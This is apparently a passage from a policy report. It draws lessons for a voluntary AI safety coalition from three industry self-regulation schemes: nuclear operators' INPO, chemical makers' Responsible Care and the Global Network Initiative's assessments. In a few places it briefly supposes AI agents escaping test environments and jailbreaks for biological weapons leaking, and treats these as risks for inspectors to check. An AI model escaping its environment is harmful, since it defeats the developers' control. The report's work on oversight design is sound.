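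This arrangement reduced what the public could learn. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately. One concerned a relief valve that could disable a safety system if workers set it wrongly. The NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period, so it dropped only a small share. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

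In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on incidents at plants, which are separate from the inspection reports and grades. The NRC refused, and the project sued. After several rulings, the full D.C. Circuit sided with the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992).

Under the court's rule, if a company voluntarily gives the government commercial information of a kind that it would not normally publish, the agency can keep it confidential without showing that publication would do harm. For information that the law required a company to supply, the court kept an older and stricter test, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes. Under that test, the agency could withhold information only if publishing it was likely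 either to make it harder for the government to get such information or to cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The NRC could have forced INPO to hand over the reports but had not, and the court still treated them as voluntary submissions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), it rejected the competitive harm test, so companies no longer have to prove such harm to protect information they are required to submit.

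Under the ruling, an AI developer that volunteers an incident report to a federal agency can expect the agency to have good grounds for refusing a journalist's request for it. The ruling doesn't give the report the same protection in a victim's lawsuit. INPO's members avoid using INPO documents in litigation, but they can't commit anyone else to doing the same.

### Whether secrecy produces candour

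INPO says it keeps its reports secret because they depend on people talking freely about why they and their colleagues made mistakes. Records may show that a technician skipped a check, for example, but only the technician can explain that everybody skips it because the instrument is behind a hot pipe. INPO officials told GAO that if the reports became public, utilities would become defensive and aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence.

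*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1990) records Public Citizen's reply that operators already had to file public reports, which often described human error and which the NRC and INPO accepted were truthful as far as they went. Public Citizen also argued that employees have more to fear from their employers than from the press, and INPO did not hide its sources from their employers. INPO answered that its reports had never led to a source being punished.

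The trial judge ruled for the NRC, but conceded that testimony could not settle in advance whether publication would reduce candour. He relied instead on the damage publication would do to relations between the NRC and INPO, because INPO had said it would stop sharing its reports voluntarily. The decision is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes people candid. Peach Bottom is some evidence that secrecy isn't enough, because the company's managers concealed the facts from INPO even though INPO kept its members' secrets.

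The stronger objection is that the public can't check the results. Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas that INPO covered, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The NRC may have known about some of these problems and thought them minor, but outsiders can't tell without seeing both sets of reports. People living near a plant would also want to know if it had received a low grade.

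A coalition could keep interviews permanently secret and still publish more than INPO does. Each year it could announce how many members received each grade and name any member with a 4 or a 5 in two successive inspections. Under that rule, Peach Bottom's neighbours would have learned of its grades in November 1986, more than four months before the shutdown.

Naming companies would put more pressure on the people who give the grades, so member companies shouldn't control the grading. INPO already has a suitable model in the separate board that decides whether to accredit each plant's training programmes. The board uses evidence that INPO's staff collect, and no more than two of its five sitting members may represent utilities.

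### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop them | The NRC licenses every plant and can close it | No US licence and no regulator with that job |
| A shared insurer | NEIL reads the grades and uses them to set premiums | No equivalent |
| Little competition for customers | Most were regional monopolies in the 1980s | They compete directly |
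| Harm from one another's accidents | Every operator could suffer for one plant's failure | Likely after a disaster, less so after a small incident |
| A small group | 26 utilities in 2011 | About half a dozen leading American companies |

The most serious gap is the lack of a regulator. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that the US government can stop a model in an emergency, but no agency is responsible for reviewing an inspector's report on a developer and deciding whether the company may continue operating. The planned AI standards authority could only expel a member that behaved as Philadelphia Electric did.

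Developers could create a shared insurer without waiting for Congress. Six companies might pool their insurance for damage caused by escaped agents and charge members with poor inspection grades more. Each would then lose money if another's carelessness caused damage. But a pool of six spreads risk badly. Federal law also limits what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident, and AI developers have no such protection. The insurer would probably have to cap its payments well below the cost of a disaster.

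Competition is harder to overcome. Philadelphia Electric could not take customers from a utility in Ohio, so the two could exchange engineers at little risk. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see work that OpenAI would want to copy. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected similar trouble with trade secrets and antitrust law if oil companies copied INPO. Inspections can survive some competition. Utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them rivals, though they withheld data on costs and sales. But they had trusted INPO for years by then, and AI developers would be rivals from the start.

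An AI inspectorate could therefore rely on permanent staff, with help from specialists who don't work for a leading developer. It could also leave training methods out of its inspections. To check whether an agent can escape from a test environment, an inspector needs to see the network connections, credentials and monitoring, but not how the company trained the model.

A private meeting would also be easier to hold with half a dozen chief executives than with 26, though getting them all to attend may be harder. Mark Zuckerberg, who has rejected industry-wide safety standards, would have little reason to attend a meeting where a body set up by his competitors announced Meta's grade.

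## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical makers also promised to regulate themselves after a disaster, through a programme called Responsible Care, but for more than 15 years no outsider had to check whether they did. Economists have since found that members did not cut their toxic emissions any faster than other chemical companies. Compulsory audits, which began in 2005, made no difference that researchers could detect. However, the programme may have prevented many accidents.

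### Principles, codes and self-assessment

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry started Responsible Care soon afterwards, and by 2000 the industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership in the late 1980s.

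Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. No company in the association could solve this problem alone, because industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Careless companies therefore damaged the reputation of careful ones, much as they did in the nuclear industry.

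Members pledged to follow ten guiding principles, which are listed in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory*. Under the two that concern information, members promised to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public, and to share their experience with others who make or handle chemicals. The bylaws required them only to make "good-faith efforts".

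Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, process safety, distribution, workers' health, emergency planning and the safe use of products. The codes required practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices.

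Checks came slowly. The table draws mainly on Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*.

| Year | Who could see how a member was doing |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Members assess themselves, and only a hired consultant sees each company's results |
| 1994 | A member may invite a team of industry managers and local residents to review its systems |
| 1996 | The names of slow members go to a committee of the board |
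| 1998 | Each member must publish at least one goal and its progress towards it |
| 2000 | The board decides to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and show the ranking to members |
| 2005 | Certification by outside auditors becomes compulsory |

The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by 2000. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox blame this partly on antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another. Nash reports that some companies resigned under pressure to improve, so the pressure had some effect. But when a company resigned quietly, the public did not learn why.

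### How a weak member gains from the name

A programme without checks can benefit a careless company more than a careful one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Responsible Care name brings each member $1 million a year in goodwill and lighter scrutiny. Following the codes properly costs $3 million a year, while only filling in the forms costs $100,000. The careless company would gain $900,000 a year by belonging, and the careful one would lose $2 million unless it benefited in some other way, for example by protecting a famous brand.

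Companies may join a programme because they have something to hide, which economists call adverse selection, or slacken after joining, which they call moral hazard. King and Lenox describe a programme with these problems as a "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike to anyone who can't inspect them. Membership can also work as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can point to the codes as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

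In the example, a member saves $2.9 million a year by shirking. If auditors catch a shirker with probability *q* and the penalty costs it *F*, proper compliance pays only when

*q* × *F* > $2.9 million.

If public expulsion would cost the company $10 million, auditors would have to catch more than 29% of shirkers each year. If the association never expels anyone and has no other penalty, even perfect inspection would not deter shirking.

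### Members' toxic emissions

Researchers could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

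A simple total of pounds released would treat food colouring like a chemical weapon, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's weighted emissions were

*E* = sum of (*e* ÷ *t*) over all the chemicals,

where *e* is the number of pounds released and *t* is the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that figure.

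Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the programme did harm. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts even though non-members had made them too.

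The evidence for moral hazard is stronger than the evidence that polluters joined to hide their poor records. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join the programme after 1990, or of clean ones to leave. The association had required its existing members to adopt Responsible Care, so most of the programme's weak participants probably already belonged to the association.

Comparing members with non-members can still mislead if whatever leads a company to join also affects its pollution. For instance, companies with old, dirty plants might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem using a larger set of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would influence a company's decision to join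 but not the pollution of the plant they were studying.

Some of these influences came from the company's other plants. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, the decision also covers Dow's Louisiana plant, even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. Many companies own only one plant, so to cover the full set the researchers used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry. They could then estimate the effect of membership from the variation in membership that these outside influences explained.

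On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The comparison between a company's plants assumes that they don't share cleaner technology, but Dow's engineers might well take a fix from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants, measured pollution per employee and found no statistically significant average effect. The evidence that the programme failed to cut emissions is much stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

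### Fewer accidents

By contrast, the same two economists estimate that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital.

This result depends heavily on the correction for self-selection, because members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The researchers' model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. When the researchers compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main figure. Both methods still show a reduction, and even the smaller one would be worthwhile.

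Slides on the study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explain why Responsible Care might improve safety without reducing pollution. Chief executives had to sign an annual report on their company's record, and executives of leading companies pressed those that lagged behind at regional meetings. This attention can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and a company may save nothing by cutting releases that the law allows.

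A voluntary AI coalition might likewise persuade developers to secure their test environments, because an escaped agent harms the company that loses control of it. Reporting the escape to competitors is more like cutting pollution, since it mostly benefits others.

### Compulsory audits

In 2002 the association announced that it would replace the codes with a single management system and require members to have it certified. One reason was the criticism from researchers. Another was that laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

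Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, they read its policies and records, watch people work and interview employees. An outside accreditation board monitors the audit firms, which gives them more independence than the White House Accord guarantees its auditors. The association uses its own governance process to deal with companies that don't meet their audit obligations.

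To measure the effect, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years:

effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before).

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected everyone, such as better technology. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

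Both studies could have missed a small or delayed benefit. The 2013 draft of the emissions study found signs that members were starting to do better than non-members in 2009 and 2010. But those years followed a deep recession, which may have affected the two groups' output differently.

The most likely explanation for the lack of effect is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, and the certificate doesn't require any particular level of emissions. The audits raised the chance of catching a company with no system, but hardly changed the chance of catching one that had a system and polluted as before. Similarly, an AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had an incident-reporting procedure could miss one that had a procedure but didn't report its incidents. To detect this, the auditor could pick 50 serious events from the developer's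 logs and check how many the developer had reported.

Certification also left the association in charge of disciplining its members. In 2012, 21 state legislators asked it to expel three makers of flame retardants after the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the industry had misrepresented the science on their products. The association replied that the companies had "great confidence in their chemistries" and would release existing safety research, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* (2012). The association may have been right about the chemistry, but a body that lobbies for its members has a conflict of interest when it judges them.

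### The industry's reply and its figures

Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, said the association was taking the early research seriously and pointed to the new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, as Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry resisted at first but then changed the programme's leadership and added outside checks and a disciplinary system. He thinks these changes helped and cites a paper he co-wrote in 2005, but that was too early to show much about what the audits achieved.

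The American Chemistry Council now says its members' worker-safety rate is three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. That fits the finding on accidents, but a comparison of averages can't separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joins.

Responsible Care's pollution figures are harder to interpret. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had grown by 14%. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since 2017. It also replaced total sulphur oxide emissions with emissions intensity, which can fall even when total emissions rise.

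Academic studies have a related weakness, because the EPA figures they use also come from the companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox relied on those entries to estimate the size of plants in some years. They also concede that members may report their emissions more carefully than others, and so appear to pollute more. If joining the programme led a plant to search harder for leaks, its reported pollution could rise without any change in its real pollution, so part of the 15.9% might reflect better measurement.

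### From emissions to shared information

None of these studies measured whether members became more willing to share information. A company's pollution record does not show whether it would warn others about a faulty valve. The studies do show that belonging to a programme is poor evidence of good conduct when nobody checks that conduct. It would be reasonable to expect that an unchecked promise to report incidents is also poor evidence that a company will report them, but that is an inference from one industry and one kind of behaviour.

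Checking companies' conduct would also be harder in AI. The law required chemical companies to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Researchers studying the White House pledges could use only what AI companies chose to publish.

The little direct evidence on sharing comes from a 1995 study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard, which King and Lenox cite. It found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme, and that information flowed more easily among the more advanced ones. The pattern is plausible despite the small sample, because a company needs competent staff both to describe its own failures usefully and to act on reports of other companies' failures. Small developers in an AI coalition could therefore learn the least from the reports.

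## Independent assessment in the Global Network Initiative

The chemical industry's own association judged whether its members kept their Responsible Care promises. In the Global Network Initiative (GNI), outsiders help judge the companies. Human rights groups, academics and investors sit on its board alongside technology companies. The board reads confidential reports on how each company answered government demands for censorship and user data, then votes on whether the company made a good-faith effort to protect its users. The outsiders see far more than the public does, but each company chooses and pays its own assessor, and every company passed in GNI's first four rounds of assessments.

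### The documents and the board

GNI began in 2008 with 22 members. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* (2017) traces GNI's origins to violations of privacy and free expression in China and elsewhere, in which technology companies were allegedly complicit. In the best-known case, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao.

The Global Network Initiative's *Core Commitments* (2008) describes three founding documents. The principles commit members to advancing freedom of expression and privacy, and the implementation guidelines explain how a company can put the principles into practice. The governance, accountability and learning framework set up the board and the system of checks. GNI now covers governance in a separate charter.

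When a national law conflicts with international human rights standards, companies promise to look for ways to avoid or reduce the harm. They don't promise to refuse every bad order, which could put their local staff in prison. If police demanded a journalist's whole mailbox, for example, a company might ask for the legal basis, read the order narrowly and hand over one week of messages, or challenge the order in court.

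The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* divides the board among four groups and adds an independent chair. Major decisions need approval from two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group.

| Group | Seats | Votes a major decision needs from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
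| Independent chair | 1 | None |
| Whole board | 13 | 9 |

Major decisions include changing the core documents, removing the chair, ruling on a company's conduct and expelling a member. The companies therefore can't rewrite the rules by themselves, unlike the ten premier members in the earlier example based on OSERA's charter. Two of the three NGOs, or the one investor alone, can block a favourable ruling on a company's conduct.

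The same rule also protects companies, because four of the six company representatives can block an expulsion even if everyone else on the board wants it. Board members from outside the companies can refuse to approve a company's conduct, but they can't expel it without support from other companies' representatives.

### How an assessment works

A new member of the Global Network Initiative assesses itself after a year. After that, an outside assessor reviews it every two or three years, following the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

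GNI's accountability committee accredits the assessors. The committee is open to all members that meet its training and confidentiality conditions. There were 13 accredited assessors in 2024, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*. The company being assessed picks one, negotiates the fee and pays it. Any GNI member can object that the assessor isn't independent, and the board then decides by simple majority.

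The assessor first checks whether the company has suitable policies and procedures, then looks at how they worked in about eight real cases. At least four of these cases should normally concern specific government demands, two about expression and two about privacy. Suppose a government ordered a video platform to remove an opposition party's films two days before an election. The assessor would read the order and the company's records, and interview the people who decided how to respond.

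GNI's non-company members suggest cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they leave out a suggested case, the assessor's report must name it and explain why. This rule is useful because a company can't leave out an awkward case that was suggested without the reviewers finding out.

The company may write the first draft of most of the report, but the assessor must verify it. The company may also withhold material because of secrecy laws, legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or competition. It must describe the withheld material as specifically as practicable, and the assessor must state whether the gaps affected the review. The company has two chances to correct errors and remove confidential material before the reviewers see the report, and GNI's antitrust lawyers also check it.

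| | Assessor | Reviewers and board | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal files and interviews | Sees what the company doesn't withhold | Don't see them | Doesn't see them |
| Case studies | Sees them in full | See them without the material the company removed | Sees them combined, and mostly without names |
| Verdict | Gives evidence but has no vote | Decide it | Sees it in GNI's annual report |

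A task force drawn at random from the accountability committee reviews the report. Members can read it on a secure website for three weeks before they meet, but can't download or print it. At the meeting, they spend at least an hour on each company, questioning both the company and the assessor. The task force votes without the company under review, using the same two-thirds rule as the board. The board makes the final decision.

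GNI publishes the verdict in its annual report. The company must also report the outcome to the public, in any format, within six months or as soon as it can after that. In its toolkit, GNI asks companies to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass", which is sensible because the verdict is only about whether the company is acting in good faith and improving.

If an assessment finds a problem, the Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* requires the company to write a plan to correct it, with a timetable and a way to measure success. The board can also put a company under special review for 120 days and can extend that period. The final penalty is expulsion, and an expelled company can reapply after two years.

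GNI has a written answer to each of the five questions about a published commitment. Its answer to the first, what a member must do, is the weakest because reviewers can disagree about what counts as a good-faith effort.

### Thirty favourable verdicts

GNI's fourth round of assessments, completed in 2021/22, covered 11 companies: BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone and Yahoo. The board found that all 11 were making good-faith efforts. It had reached the same verdict on every company in the earlier rounds (three in the first, five in the second and 11 in the third), so all 30 assessments ended favourably.

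Several things could explain this record. Companies that treat users badly may never join, or members may fix their problems before the assessor arrives. The standard is also lenient, because a company with a poor record can meet it by improving. The public can't tell how much each explanation matters because the case details are confidential.

Eight cases is also a small sample for a company that receives thousands of government demands a year. If a company mishandles 5% of them and the assessor picks four at random, there is an 81% chance that none of the four will be a mishandled case. With 50 random cases, the chance would be only 8%. The NGOs make it more likely that assessors find problems by suggesting difficult cases, but they can only suggest cases they have heard about.

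The fifth round is still under way. In January 2025, Aung expected all the round's assessments to take place by the end of that year (*Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, 2025). Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom finished theirs in 2025 (Anjum, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, 2026), and others followed in 2026. The recommendations were mild. The reviewers advised Zoom to set up a human rights team under a senior director, and MTN, an African telecoms company, to simplify its human rights handbook for local staff.

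Results for the companies assessed in 2026 are due in 2027. Under the toolkit's original timetable, the last group's review period began in October 2022, so the public could wait more than four years to learn how some decisions were assessed.

*GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) reports that GNI gained 19 members in 2025, bringing the total to 125. AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, completed a year as an observer in November 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases*. In 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine because Egypt had used its technology for censorship and surveillance, then lifted the restrictions after the company changed its practices. Membership might help such a company improve, or might only make it look better, and outsiders can't yet tell which because observers don't undergo assessment.

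Some companies have dropped out of the assessments. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* lists BT and Vodafone in the fourth round but not in the fifth. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists Millicom and Telefónica in the third round, but they were missing from the fourth. The lists don't give reasons. Because the initiative is voluntary, it can assess only companies that stay in it.

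Ranking Digital Rights, which grades companies on their policies, provides a little outside evidence on members' behaviour. It found that only three of 12 telecoms companies (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) disclosed how many orders to shut down networks they had received. GNI has assessed all three at some point. But more open companies may also be more willing to join GNI, and three companies are too few to separate this from any effect of membership.

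### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's resignation

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described surveillance programmes that reportedly involved several of GNI's corporate members. Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* names Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook among the members at the time.

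The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member of GNI, resigned on 10 October. It had lost confidence that the companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems, and would no longer sign joint statements with them. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly created.

GNI's rules on withheld information show why the EFF's concern was reasonable. Suppose a court secretly orders a company to give the government access to its customers' messages and forbids it to reveal the order. The company can't tell the assessor what it is withholding, so the assessor, unaware that anything is missing, reports having had enough access. The report would look the same if there were no order, so the board couldn't learn anything about secret surveillance from a favourable verdict.

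NGOs with a seat on the board still can't vote on how a company handled a secret order, because nobody is allowed to mention it. An assessor could still check how the same company answered police demands in other countries that weren't secret, so the review has some value. But it is misleading to present the verdict as covering everything a company does with its users' data.

GNI responded by campaigning against the secrecy, which was reasonable because only the government could lift the restrictions. In November 2013 it joined companies and civil society groups in an open letter that asked Congress to reform surveillance and welcomed the USA FREEDOM Act bill (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). But GNI also continued its assessments, and in January 2014, three months after the EFF left, it reported that Google, Microsoft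 and Yahoo all complied with its principles (Access Now, *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*).

A version of the bill became law in 2015. It lets companies publish the number of national security demands they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. Because the lowest range starts at zero, a company reporting in that range still can't confirm that it has received any.

After the EFF resigned, *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) announced the departure of another outside member, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which had spent a year urging GNI to become stronger. Public resignation is one of the few penalties outside members can impose without the companies' votes, though each can use it only once.

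### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

GNI's assessors, like the auditors hired under the White House Accord, have a reason to be lenient with a company that might rehire them. For 12 months after an assessment, GNI bars assessors from taking a job with the company or doing GNI-related work for it. But assessments are two or three years apart, so the company can hire the same firm for the next one.

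Assessors can also earn money by helping companies prepare. Holistic AI, which describes itself as an accredited assessor, advertises software and advice for companies facing a GNI assessment. The 12-month rule would stop it from advising a company it had just assessed, but it could advise one member and assess another. A firm known for harsh assessments might then struggle to sell advice.

GNI limits the damage a lenient assessor can do by leaving the verdict to the task force and the board, whereas the Accord has no outside body to reach one. A GNI assessor can leave out an awkward fact but can't declare that the company has passed. The task force still depends on the assessor's evidence, and its members may not ask for confidential facts that the report leaves out.

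A better arrangement would have someone other than the company choose and pay the assessor. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered.

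GNI could do something similar without a regulator. Its companies could pay into a fund according to their size, and its non-company members could assign the assessors. To protect its secrets, each company might have the right to reject two assessors from the list.

### Lessons for an AI coalition

Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both GNI and the Frontier Model Forum. Google has been through five GNI assessments and Meta four, so both companies have already accepted a system in which outsiders read confidential reports about them and vote on their conduct. They would find it hard to argue that such a system could not work for AI safety.

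An AI coalition could copy the board's voting rule, so that member companies couldn't weaken the confidentiality terms or approve one another's conduct without outside votes. It could also let outsiders suggest cases and require a written reason for leaving any out. If safety researchers heard that a developer had released a model despite a worrying test result, they could suggest the case, and the assessor would have to examine the release or explain why not.

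GNI's practice of discussing current cases would also be useful to AI safety coalitions. A company can present a difficult case to the accountability committee before its assessment and get advice in time to use it. The assessor later checks that the company's account was accurate. An AI developer could present a case within weeks of an agent's escape from a test, whereas a review every two or three years might concern a model no longer in use.

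Files about dangerous capabilities would need tighter control than GNI reports. A leaked GNI report could embarrass a company, anger a government or endanger particular users, but a leaked jailbreak for making a biological weapon could endanger anyone. Up to 25 people might read a report if GNI's task force and board were both full and nobody served on both. With the 0.5% chance of a leak per reader assumed earlier, the chance that the report leaks would be about 12%. It would be 2% if the only readers were one assessor and three specialist reviewers.

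Most reviewers wouldn't need the dangerous details, so the assessor could remove the prompts and biological details. To judge whether a company behaved responsibly, reviewers need to know what its test found, who learned of the result, and what the company did before release. But when the company and the assessor disagree about how serious a finding is, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5, someone has to examine the finding itself. Two of the specialists could do that at the company's office and report their conclusion without revealing the method.

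Competition would cause more trouble in an AI safety coalition than it does in GNI, where Meta can read about Google's response to a censorship order without learning much about Google's next product. Rival developers should not review reports on one another's unreleased models, so the coalition would have to drop GNI's rule that half the companies must approve each verdict.

Fear of lawsuits would also be a bigger obstacle than in GNI, where the pressure usually comes from a government and the company can say it tried to resist.

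Government secrecy could cause the same problem in AI as it did in 2013. If a developer tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with a government laboratory, the results might be classified. An assessor with a security clearance could read them but might not be allowed to tell the board anything. Before the work began, the coalition could ask the government to let the assessor state only whether the company acted on the results. If the government refused, the published verdict should include a note that it doesn't cover classified tests.
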